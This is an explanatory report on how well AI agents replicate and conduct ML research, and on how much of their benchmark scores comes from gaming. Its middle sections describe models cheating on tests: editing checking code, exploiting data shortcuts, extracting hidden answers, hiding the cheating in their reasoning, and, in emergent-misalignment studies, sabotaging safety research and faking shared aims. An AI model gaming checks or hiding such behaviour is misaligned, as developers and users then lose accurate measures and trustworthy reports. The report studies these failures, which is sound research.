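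Agents can still help people replicate research faster. In a small randomised experiment with 20 ML and social science papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people working with an agent took less than half as long to reproduce the results as people working alone. The true saving is probably larger, because a fifth of those working alone hit the three-hour limit before finishing.

### Filling in a missing method

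Hua, Hua and colleagues made the 212 challenges in *ResearchCodeBench* by taking the repositories of 20 ML papers published in 2024 and 2025 and deleting pieces of the code that implements each paper's main contribution. The model receives the paper and the surrounding code in a single prompt and writes the missing code. Tests written by experts then check its code against the original implementation.

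On a subset of especially hard challenges, the best model succeeded on only 33% of its first attempts. The models handled basic Python syntax well but mainly struggled to match the code to the algorithm the paper's authors intended.

Mistakes in implementing a paper's method can be hard to notice. Suppose a paper's training objective takes the logarithm of an average probability, but the model writes code that averages the logarithms instead. For probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the paper's formula gives −0.69 and the code gives −1.20. The program still runs without an error message, and training may still make progress, so practice at reading error messages won't help the model catch the mistake.

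Practice at testing code could help with this work. The models in this benchmark wrote one answer and couldn't run it, so the results measure only first drafts. An agent could work out a small case by hand and check that its code gives the same number. Surge AI's coding-trained model did something similar when it built a physics problem with a known solution. Coding RL might therefore help more when a model works as an agent than when it gives a single response, but Hua and colleagues didn't test that.

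The tested models are also well behind current ones, since their training data all ended before 13 of the 20 papers came out. Scores were much lower on those 13 papers, and Hua and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly memorized code from older papers. The newer methods may also be harder. Memorization can't fully explain the successes, because the stronger models gained more from being given the paper.

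### Rebuilding the work from the paper alone

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent one of 20 papers from a leading ML conference, without any code, and the agent has to write a repository that reproduces the paper's experiments. The agent may search the web but not look at the authors' code. The testers then run the repository on a fresh machine, which makes it easier to spot results that the agent typed in by hand.

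Each paper has a rubric that one of its authors helped to write. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria of three kinds:

- *Code development.* The code appears to implement a particular part of the method correctly.
- *Execution.* A particular experiment actually ran.
- *Result match.* The output supports a particular finding in the paper.

The criteria form a tree, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the branches below it. Suppose an experiment has a weight of 1 for its code, 1 for running it and 2 for matching the result. An agent that writes and runs the experiment but gets different results scores 50%. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent replicated more findings.

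Grading one attempt by hand can take tens of hours, so a language model does it. Starace and colleagues compared the model's grades with those of human experts. They report an F1 score of 0.83, where random guessing gives 0.49 and perfect agreement gives 1. The score falls when the model gives credit wrongly and when it withholds credit that was due.

In the first results, from April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for ML doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%. The agents' finished scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes of the 12 hours allowed. These models are too old to show what current agents can do. OpenAI also proposed the benchmark as a measure of autonomy for developers' safety frameworks.

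A cheaper version of PaperBench grades only the code, without running it. Its scores had a correlation of just 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark, so an agent that writes plausible code may still fail to replicate the paper.

PaperBench also makes replication less underspecified by giving the agent clarifications written by each paper's original authors. A researcher replicating a paper usually has to guess those details or email the authors, who may not reply.

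### Two unpublished research questions

Replication at least has a published result to aim for. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took that away too. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the ML conference NeurIPS but not yet made public:

- *Personas.* Can researchers break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights?
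- *TabPFN.* TabPFN is a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Can a detector that sees the model's internal workings raise an alarm when new data makes its predictions worse, but not when the data changes harmlessly?

Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, including a 24-hour extension. It worked in OpenClaw, a harness that supports models from different developers, with $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and full web access. The original authors then reviewed its papers as they would conference submissions.

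The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. The research team had to patch one bug in the harness and asked for a clearer rewrite of both papers. In a survey before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

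But the authors clearly rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, Personas scored 2 and TabPFN scored 1.

In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example". The paper also recommended a detector that didn't use the model's internals, but Nguyen considered it a repeat of published methods. The detector's AUROC, a measure of how well it separates harmful changes from harmless ones (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.76 on artificial data shifts to 0.60 on real ones.

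For Personas, the agent picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose". It trained a model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words associated with it. The reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this measure could be circular, because training on that text might raise the count without giving the model much control over its personality.

Both agents also settled on an approach too early. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The TabPFN agent used small experiments to rule out six approaches in the first 14 hours, then never looked for a new one in the next 100 hours. Africa wrote that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent.

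The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. Its reports listed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found most serious, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

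Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness to check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the earlier failures. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite budgeting problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments or writing. It found and used a real dataset with a natural shift, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But the team judged that its experiments were still too small and that its paper contributed nothing new.

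Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves, which could have made them harsher. The core research team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The original authors took months, and no human researcher tried to answer either question in six days. A good researcher with that little time might also have produced a paper that NeurIPS would reject. Still, the reviewers complained mainly about poor choices, and neither Opus 4.8 agent used all the resources it had.

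The research engineering worked, so the rejections suggest that an agent can be good at carrying out experiments but poor at choosing them. In software repair, a failed test rarely means that the whole project was a bad idea, so coding RL offers little practice at abandoning a project.

### Training a small model to direct a coding agent

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, tried to train that kind of judgement directly. Their agent, Faraday, is a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. Faraday can write code itself or hand the work to Codex running GPT-5.5, which an outside estimate puts at about 5 trillion parameters. Faraday decides what to try, instructs Codex, inspects the results and can overrule Codex.

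The training tasks come from Replica, a collection of 310 tasks based on 100 papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour, on a seventh of an H200 GPU, to recreate the figure. The short limit reduces the compute each rollout uses, but it also makes the task more underspecified, because the agent often has to design a much smaller experiment that still tests the paper's claim. Faraday trained on the 242 tasks from ML papers. The other 68 come from papers that apply AI to fields such as weather forecasting and materials science.

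The reward comes from language models:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for the task. It doesn't see the original figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claim and not on details such as the range of an axis. Faraday never sees the rubric.
2. GPT-5.5 acts as judge. It has ten minutes to read the agent's code, rerun parts of it and compare the new figure with the original.
3. The judge gives five scores from 0 to 1: for the figure's resemblance to the original, support for the paper's claim, faithful implementation, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity. The reward is their average.

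Late in training, Falck and colleagues averaged three judgements per rollout to reduce noise. They also had the judge estimate how much each of the agent's turns had contributed. Unlike in basic GRPO, turn number *k* then has its own advantage:

$$A_k = u_k A \qquad \text{where} \qquad \sum_k u_k n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

*A* is the advantage of the whole rollout, *u* is the weight, and *n* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the turn. If a rollout has two turns of equal length and the more important one gets a weight of 1.6, the other gets 0.4. The total stays the same, but the more important turn has more effect on the update. When the researchers turned off this weighting late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 updates.

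Qwen with Codex as its tool was the weakest of the tested agents before the training and the strongest on average afterwards. The trained agent beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the ML tasks and 60% of the held-out science tasks. Its average score on the held-out tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

The 73% is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from the tasks Faraday trained on. With ten tasks in each of 659 updates, Faraday would have practised each task about 27 times. The 60% is more informative. Three equally good agents would each come first about a third of the time.

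### What changed in Faraday's behaviour

Falck and colleagues read the rollouts in which Faraday had its largest leads. Faraday often ran the experiment that the paper described, while the other agents found a way to produce a similar figure without it:

- One figure shows small neural networks that learn to produce regular pulses. When training failed, Codex started to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found training settings that worked. GPT-5.5 on its own pushed the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a favourable moment in training to report.
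- Another tests whether skills that an agent learns while exploring the game Minecraft help it with new tasks. Faraday included a learning phase. Claude supplied a ready-made library of skills, so its experiment couldn't test whether the agent had learned anything.
- A third shows that more pretraining data improves predictions about unfamiliar materials. Faraday repeated each setting five times and reported the spread, while GPT-5.5 ran each setting once.

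These are Faraday's best cases. On average across the training tasks, it still led Claude, but mainly in its use of the computing budget and its support for the paper's claim. It only matched Claude on faithful implementation and scientific integrity. Much of what Faraday learned may therefore be how to use an hour well, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed to do with six days.

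Researchers who wrote four of the original papers had mixed opinions of Faraday's work. One praised a "nice and clever toy task design", while another thought the problem Faraday had chosen was probably too easy.

### How far to trust the judge

All of Faraday's scores depend on the model judge, so Falck and colleagues compared it with human experts. In one study, 19 participants ranked six rollouts for each of ten tasks, without knowing which agent had produced them. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the fraction of pairs that two rankings place in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

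| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two separate runs | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge without task rubrics, two separate runs | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a human expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and a human expert | 0.15 | 58% |

The experts often disagreed with each other, so no judge could have matched them all closely. The researchers also chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed, and agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks. When the judges ranked a pair differently, people agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

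The rubric judge's repeated scores match each other much more closely than they match people's scores. Random scoring errors would largely average out over tens of thousands of training rollouts, but consistent biases wouldn't. If the judge scores a certain style of experiment higher than experts do, Faraday will have learned to produce that style.

In another study, 11 participants ranked the work of Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5 without knowing which was which. They ranked Faraday first in 71% of the 41 rankings, compared with about a third expected by chance. But the study only included cases where the judge had already given Faraday a lead of at least 0.2, so it shows that people mostly agree with the judge about Faraday's clearest wins. It doesn't show that they would prefer Faraday on average.

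Faraday's 6% lead might shrink under rubrics written by experts, because its training and testing used the same rubric-writing method and the same type of judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading, reports that model-written rubrics tend to be consistent within one model but vary a lot between models, and that bad rubrics can do harm.

One result suggests that Faraday learned more than the judge's preferences. Over 24 rounds, Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final instructions described the failures the judge had criticised, but GPT-5.5 still did hardly any better. If a few simple preferences explained Faraday's lead, telling GPT-5.5 about them should have closed more of the gap.

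### Judgement and coding skill

GPT-5.5 wrote code both on its own and as Faraday's tool, but it did better work when Faraday was in charge, so coding ability can't have been its only limitation. Simply adding a second model doesn't explain the improvement, because the untrained Qwen used the same tool poorly. One thing GPT-5.5 probably lacked was judgement about underspecified work, such as which part of an experiment matters and how to shrink the experiment without losing its point.

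It is unclear how large a part this plays. Gains of 6% and 8% are modest, and without human scores on the same tasks it is hard to say how much room for improvement there was. Hour-long tasks may also be too short for good judgement to make much difference. Faraday beat Claude on five of eight larger replications, which allowed up to eight hours and eight GPUs, but eight replications are too few to support a conclusion.

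Faraday also doesn't prove that coding RL can't teach this judgement, because Falck and colleagues had no copy of their model trained with coding RL for comparison. Such a copy might also have learned to notice when Codex was taking a shortcut. The teams that trained models on Kaggle competitions lacked this comparison too.

Judgement wasn't enough without strong coding, though. When the researchers trained Qwen on Replica without Codex, it did worse at the same stage of training, even with twice as long per task, and its performance collapsed after about 300 updates. They also took an early version of Faraday that had only used a smaller coding model, GPT-5.4 mini, and gave it GPT-5.5 instead. Its scores on the held-out tasks rose without further training. GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4 mini at much more than coding, but the model directing it stayed the same, so a stronger coding agent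 evidently improves replication.

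## How much of a high score comes from gaming the metric?

How much of a high score comes from gaming depends mostly on whether the agent can access or exploit the scoring. On an engineering benchmark with an isolated grader, cheating added almost nothing to any model's score. On ML tasks with a visible score and a shortcut in the data, agents cheated in more than half of the runs. METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changes more than twentyfold depending on how METR counts runs that involve cheating.

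### How training can reward cheating

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, and a grader usually measures only part of what its designers want. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment that measures reward and actual success separately. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another, and it can edit both. It earns reward if the check passes. The researchers also test whether the answer solves the original puzzle, but they don't use that result in training.

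Six of the eight models that the researchers trained directly in this environment learned to solve more puzzles without learning to cheat. The researchers then had models imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions cheated, which was enough to change the outcome for several models. Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of the puzzles. The imitation data had gone through a common filter that keeps only solutions that pass the check, but successful cheating passes too.

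GRPO can turn a rare trick into a common one. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard task fail without cheating and the eighth passes by cheating. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. On an easy task where every attempt passes, cheating gets no advantage. A model is therefore most likely to learn to cheat from tasks just beyond its ability.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, ran coding RL on four open models with test software that a submission could manipulate, and used a stricter grader only to audit the results. When the prompt described the test software's weaknesses, the pass rate on those tests rose during training, while the pass rate under the stricter grader stayed near zero. Anyone who saw only the training reward would have thought the models were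 getting better at programming. Prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it.

### Openings in ML tasks

Software repair with hidden tests gives an agent fairly few ways to cheat. ML engineering often gives it more:

- The agent can see its score, so it can find out immediately whether a trick works.
- The evaluation data may be on the same machine, or may overlap with the training data.
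- In performance engineering, the agent's code may be able to interfere with the timer.
- The agent may be able to affect the baseline. A speedup is the baseline's time divided by the agent's, so making a 10-second baseline take 20 seconds doubles the speedup without any faster code.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's broader set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which works out to at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that the visible scoring code on RE-Bench may have made cheating easier and drawn o3's attention to the possibility, but RE-Bench also had harder tasks and a different harness, which could explain some of the difference. Not all of the cheating came from misunderstanding the task. In one case, METR asked o3 ten times whether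 its plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

Later tests used newer models. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, put the shortcut in the data and left the scoring code alone. Their agents had to make predictions from artificial tables, and could see their score on a public test set but not on a second, hidden one. In one task, each row belongs to an entity such as a user or device:

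$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here *y* is the number to predict, *x* is the row's features, *β* is the pattern a model can legitimately learn, and *b* is an offset specific to entity *e*. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can get a very good score by looking up each entity's average *y*. The hidden test set has new entities, so the lookup doesn't help there.

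*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, runs its grader where the agent can't access it. The table compares its results with those from ML tasks, including those in DeltaML-Bench, where agents try to improve on published results.

| Tester | Tasks | Models | Runs with detected gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OWE-Bench* | Engineering projects, isolated grader | 14 models | 1.3% |
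| Moukpe and colleagues | DeltaML-Bench, search harness | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% |
| Moukpe and colleagues | DeltaML-Bench, plain harness | GPT-5 | 10.9% (6 hours), 9.4% (12 hours) |
| Moukpe and colleagues | DeltaML-Bench, plain harness | Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% (6 hours), 47.9% (12 hours) |
| Prasad and colleagues | Predictions from tables, planted shortcuts | 7 models | 57.1% (from 20.8% to 76.1% by model) |

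The teams counted different things, so the rates are only roughly comparable. *OWE-Bench* includes failed attempts to cheat, while Prasad and colleagues judged whether the final solution relied on the shortcut. Some of their cases are debatable. In half the runs, the instructions asked only for a better public score, and many data scientists would consider an entity's average a good feature if the same entities will appear in future data. But in the other half, the instructions explicitly warned against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54%.

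On DeltaML-Bench, the audit flagged Claude Sonnet 4's 12-hour runs in the plain harness for gaming about twice as often as those runs succeeded. It flagged none of the 576 runs scheduled in the search harness. That could mean the search harness prevents gaming, or that the audit is worse at detecting gaming there. Moukpe and colleagues didn't measure how often the audit misses gaming or flags runs without it, and they didn't test which part of the search harness might explain the lack of flags.

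### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on its suite of software tasks. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

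| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and the middle one's interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

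A made-up example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, succeeding honestly on three, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if we discard the cheating attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. With a 50% success threshold, tasks of this length are too long for the model under the first rule but not under the other two.

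Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates what a model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The best solution would be to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and R&D. It based this judgment partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

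### Judges, hidden tests and limits on submissions

A tester can have a judge read every run and score the invalid ones zero. In *OWE-Bench*, language models read all 2,912 runs, and people checked each case counted as an attempt to cheat. Only eight of the 38 attempts had earned any points, and removing those points lowered no model's average by more than 0.13. The judge had little to correct because the isolated grader had already blocked most of the attempts.

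Judges are riskier when used in training. METR warned in 2025 that punishing the cheating a monitor catches also rewards cheating it can't catch, and recommended using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing them. Some models hide their cheating even without this pressure. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, about 30% of the two Qwen models' cheating was concealed or disguised in their written reasoning, as was nearly all of Llama's and Gemma's.

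A hidden test set catches cheating that leaves nothing suspicious in the code. In the runs that Prasad and colleagues' judges labelled as cheating, median accuracy on the classification task was 25 percentage points lower on the hidden data than on the public data, compared with half a percentage point lower in the other runs. But an agent trying to raise its public score still has an incentive to cheat unless the hidden result also determines its reward.

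Limiting submissions helps with a different problem, lucky guesses that look like progress. One of Prasad and colleagues' tasks uses random labels, so no honest method can reliably beat 50%. On the smallest version, which has 20 public test rows, an agent that submitted 50 sets of random guesses would typically see a best score of about 75%. With 20,000 rows, its best would be about 51%. Fewer submissions or more test data would prevent most of this inflation, but neither stops an agent from making up a result. DeltaML-Bench accepts only one final submission per run and still has the high rates in the table.

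Asking agents not to cheat does not reliably stop them. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, a warning reduced cheating by 24 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but only 6 on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often with the warning.

### Does the habit spread?

Reinforcement learning (RL) on code could inflate ML scores if a model that learns to cheat on code also cheats on other work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models from before and after RL on reasoning tasks, including code and mathematics. In every pair, the later model gamed its instructions more often, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in others, such as customer service and sales.

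ML engineering is mostly done in code, so it may be closer to the first group. But part of the increase comes from greater ability, because some earlier models were too weak to carry out the trick. The training also covered more than code, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of coding RL.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) is the best-known study of how far reward hacking can spread. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the Anthropic study's design. Anthropic told a model about possible cheats, either in the prompt or through artificial documents in earlier training, and then applied reinforcement learning in real coding environments from its own production training. Models that learned to cheat there also behaved badly in unrelated tests,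 for example by sabotaging safety research or pretending to share their developer's aims. Researchers call this spread from narrow to general bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models and programming-contest problems. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the methods, but only the two Olmo models did so from documents alone. The broader effects were inconsistent. Averaged over six tests, the document-trained Olmo models misbehaved in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases. Much of this came from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. One Olmo model did so 65% of the time.

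*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Jose and Stastny trained the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. The runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those in a repaired version of the environment did not. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The effect of cheating on misalignment evidently depends on how the training presents it.

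These experiments provide little evidence about ML engineering. They test for sabotage, deception and blackmail, and a model could avoid all three and still tune its experiments on the test set. The researchers also deliberately made the environments easy to cheat and told the models how to do it, so the results don't show how often ordinary coding RL creates a habit of cheating.

Evidence from other coding tasks is more relevant. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that cheating learned in coding environments carried over to unfamiliar coding tasks, even in a model first trained to have a good character. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on some types of cheating and testing them on others. GPT-OSS models cheated more in the new ways whether or not the prompt asked them to, but Qwen models did so only when asked.

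A harness could also pass a model a trick that it never learned in training. Hu and colleagues gave untrained agents ten passing solutions to other problems, all written by a model that had learned to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its own solutions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. An ML harness that saves and reuses its highest-scoring programs could have the same problem if one of those programs cheats.

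### Coding RL that rewards checking

Coding RL can also teach a model to check its work rather than game the metric. The model trained on Surge AI's repository tasks had to pass hidden tests without breaking existing features, and it checked its work more carefully after training.

Hidden tests have this effect only if the answers are hidden too. During early training for *Maco-RL* (2026), models found the original fix in a project's saved history or copied working code from elsewhere on the machine. The developers removed those copies and protected the test files. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar leaks in the official versions of all four agentic benchmarks it covers.

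Two developers could both train models on software repair with hidden tests and teach them quite different habits, depending on what each developer left on the machine. Public scores on ML tasks might rise in both cases, but scores on data the agent can't see would be more likely to show which model had become a better engineer.

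## What do the developers report about their own models?

OpenAI's figures show its models improving at both coding and ML research engineering. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the gains were mostly larger on the company's ML tests than on its coding benchmarks. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from the same family, came close to Sol at coding and was far behind it on ML work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also report progress, using different tests. None of the three companies discloses how much of its reinforcement learning used ML tasks, so readers can't tell from their reports how much RL on coding contributed to the ML gains.

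### From GitHub issues to research tasks

AI developers publish many of these results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its training, abilities and risks. OpenAI's cards cover AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to help build better models. The company has changed its tests of this ability several times since 2024.

In some of the early tasks, a model had to set up AI software. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 reports that an automatic grader occasionally passed the o1 models on two of these tasks, including one that involved running a language model on a server. When people read the attempts, they found that the models had left out major parts of each task without saying so. In several attempts, the model had used an easier language model instead of Mistral 7B. OpenAI did not count any of these attempts as passes.

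In January 2025, OpenAI rated o3-mini as Medium for autonomy on a scale from Low to Critical. Its rules at the time allowed it to release a model only if the model scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. A high score for a dangerous ability could block a release, but a high score in a launch announcement helps sell the product. Because of these opposing incentives, it isn't clear whether a developer's own tests will overstate or understate what its models can do.

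*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists three tests of self-improvement:

- *SWE-bench Verified.* OpenAI used 477 of the 500 software-repair tasks, which it had checked on its own systems, and reported pass@1.
- *OpenAI PRs.* The model tries to reproduce real pull requests from OpenAI's own work.
- *PaperBench.* The model tries to replicate AI research papers from scratch.

OpenAI therefore used ordinary software repair as one sign that a model could help with AI research. The repair test was already poor at distinguishing between OpenAI's best models, with o4-mini scoring only one percentage point higher than o3.

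None of those three tests is in the suite that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also explains that the company dropped Monorepo-Bench because models were close to the maximum score, and OPQA because some problems turned out to be impossible under the test conditions, which made its results hard to interpret. For example, if a quarter of a test's problems were impossible, a perfect model would score 75% and appear to have room for improvement.

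### What the new tests measure

The new suite has five tests, and all of them involve ML or the hardware that runs it.

| Test | What the agent does | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds and resolves real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | Bugs solved, out of 41 |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes fast routines for OpenAI's own hardware | Correct output and speed compared with a baseline |
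| NanoGPT | Makes a small language model train faster on one H100 GPU | Share of the baseline's training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-trains a small base model in five hours on one H100 | Share of the gap to the official version closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solves 72 Kaggle-style problems | Rank among a set of reference solutions |

The debugging test is the most similar to software repair. Each bug took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of research ability, because it requires searching through a lot of information but often doesn't require building anything new. The test also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover bad behaviour or a faulty training environment from a real experiment. The model gets no hint about what to look for in these tasks, whereas a repair benchmark provides a bug report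 that describes the problem.

For NanoGPT, OpenAI calculates the reward from the baseline's training time and the time in the agent's trial:

$$\text{Reward} = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

"Clamp" means anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. If the baseline takes 100 minutes and the agent's version takes 90, the reward is 0.10. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it would take about 28 minutes, which is 3.6 times faster than the baseline. No agent can reach 100%, because that would mean training a model in zero time.

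PostTrainBench Lite uses the model's test scores instead:

$$\text{Reward} = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{S_{\text{trial}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{instruct}} - S_{\text{base}}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

*S* is a model's score on the target benchmark. The model is the agent's model (trial), the pretrained model that the agent started from (base) or the official post-trained version (instruct). If the base model scores 20 and the official version scores 60, an agent whose model scores 40 earns a reward of 0.5. A language model checks each trial for cheating, such as training on the test data, and gives cheating trials a reward of 0.

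The Lite version combines three base models with four target benchmarks, which cover mathematics, function calling and coding. It leaves out the full version's creative writing and health advice benchmarks, where an agent has to judge training examples that no simple program can grade. GPT-5.6 Sol did very badly on creative writing in the full version, so leaving that benchmark out probably makes the model look better. On the other hand, agents have half as much time in the Lite version, and beating the official model earns no extra credit.

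MLE-Bench Revised differs more from its public predecessor. OpenAI kept the most informative competitions and replaced the others with problems from 2025 and 2026. An agent can make up to three submissions and see its score on the test data each time, whereas the original gave no such feedback. OpenAI also replaced the human leaderboard with strong solutions generated by a harness that uses extra computing power. The agent's ordinary solution is ranked among them, so a score of 50% means the agent matched the middle of that set. It doesn't show how the agent would have done against people.

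### Gains from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives coding and ML scores for the same four models. Sol is the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family, Terra costs less, and Luna is the cheapest. The table leaves out MLE-Bench Revised, for which the announcement gives no scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Luna | Terra | Sol | Sol's gain over GPT-5.5, in points | Share of remaining gap closed |
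|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 59.4 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 5.2 | 13% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 72.7 | 5.7 | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 85.6 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 3.2 | 22% |
| Internal Research Debugging | 50.0 | 50.8 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 18.3 | 37% |
| KernelGen 1P | 29.3 | 22.4 | 49.2 | 61.1 | 31.8 | 45% |
| NanoGPT | 2.7 | 1.7 | 14.5 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 7% |
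| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8 | 29.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 11.5 | 19% |

Sol gained more percentage points on every ML test than on any of the coding benchmarks. Measured by the share of the gap closed, it still improved much more on Debugging and KernelGen than on the coding benchmarks, but it improved about as much on PostTrainBench Lite and less on NanoGPT than on any of them. On most of these measures, ML engineering improved at least as much as coding.

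Limited room for improvement doesn't fully explain Sol's small gains on the coding benchmarks, since the same announcement lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, 16 points above Sol. But the choice of ML tests probably exaggerates the gap between Sol's coding and ML gains. OpenAI had just replaced tests on which its models were nearing the maximum score, and a new model can easily make large gains on tests chosen partly because they are still hard. OpenAI may also have trained Sol on tasks similar to those in the ML suite.

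OpenAI combines its ML results into an RSI Index (for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems). Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%, which is the 16.2-point gain OpenAI advertises. The index can't be a simple average of the five tests, because Luna would then need a score of about 105% on MLE-Bench Revised to reach its index of 41.9%. OpenAI must be weighting or rescaling the results somehow, which makes the size of the gain hard to interpret.

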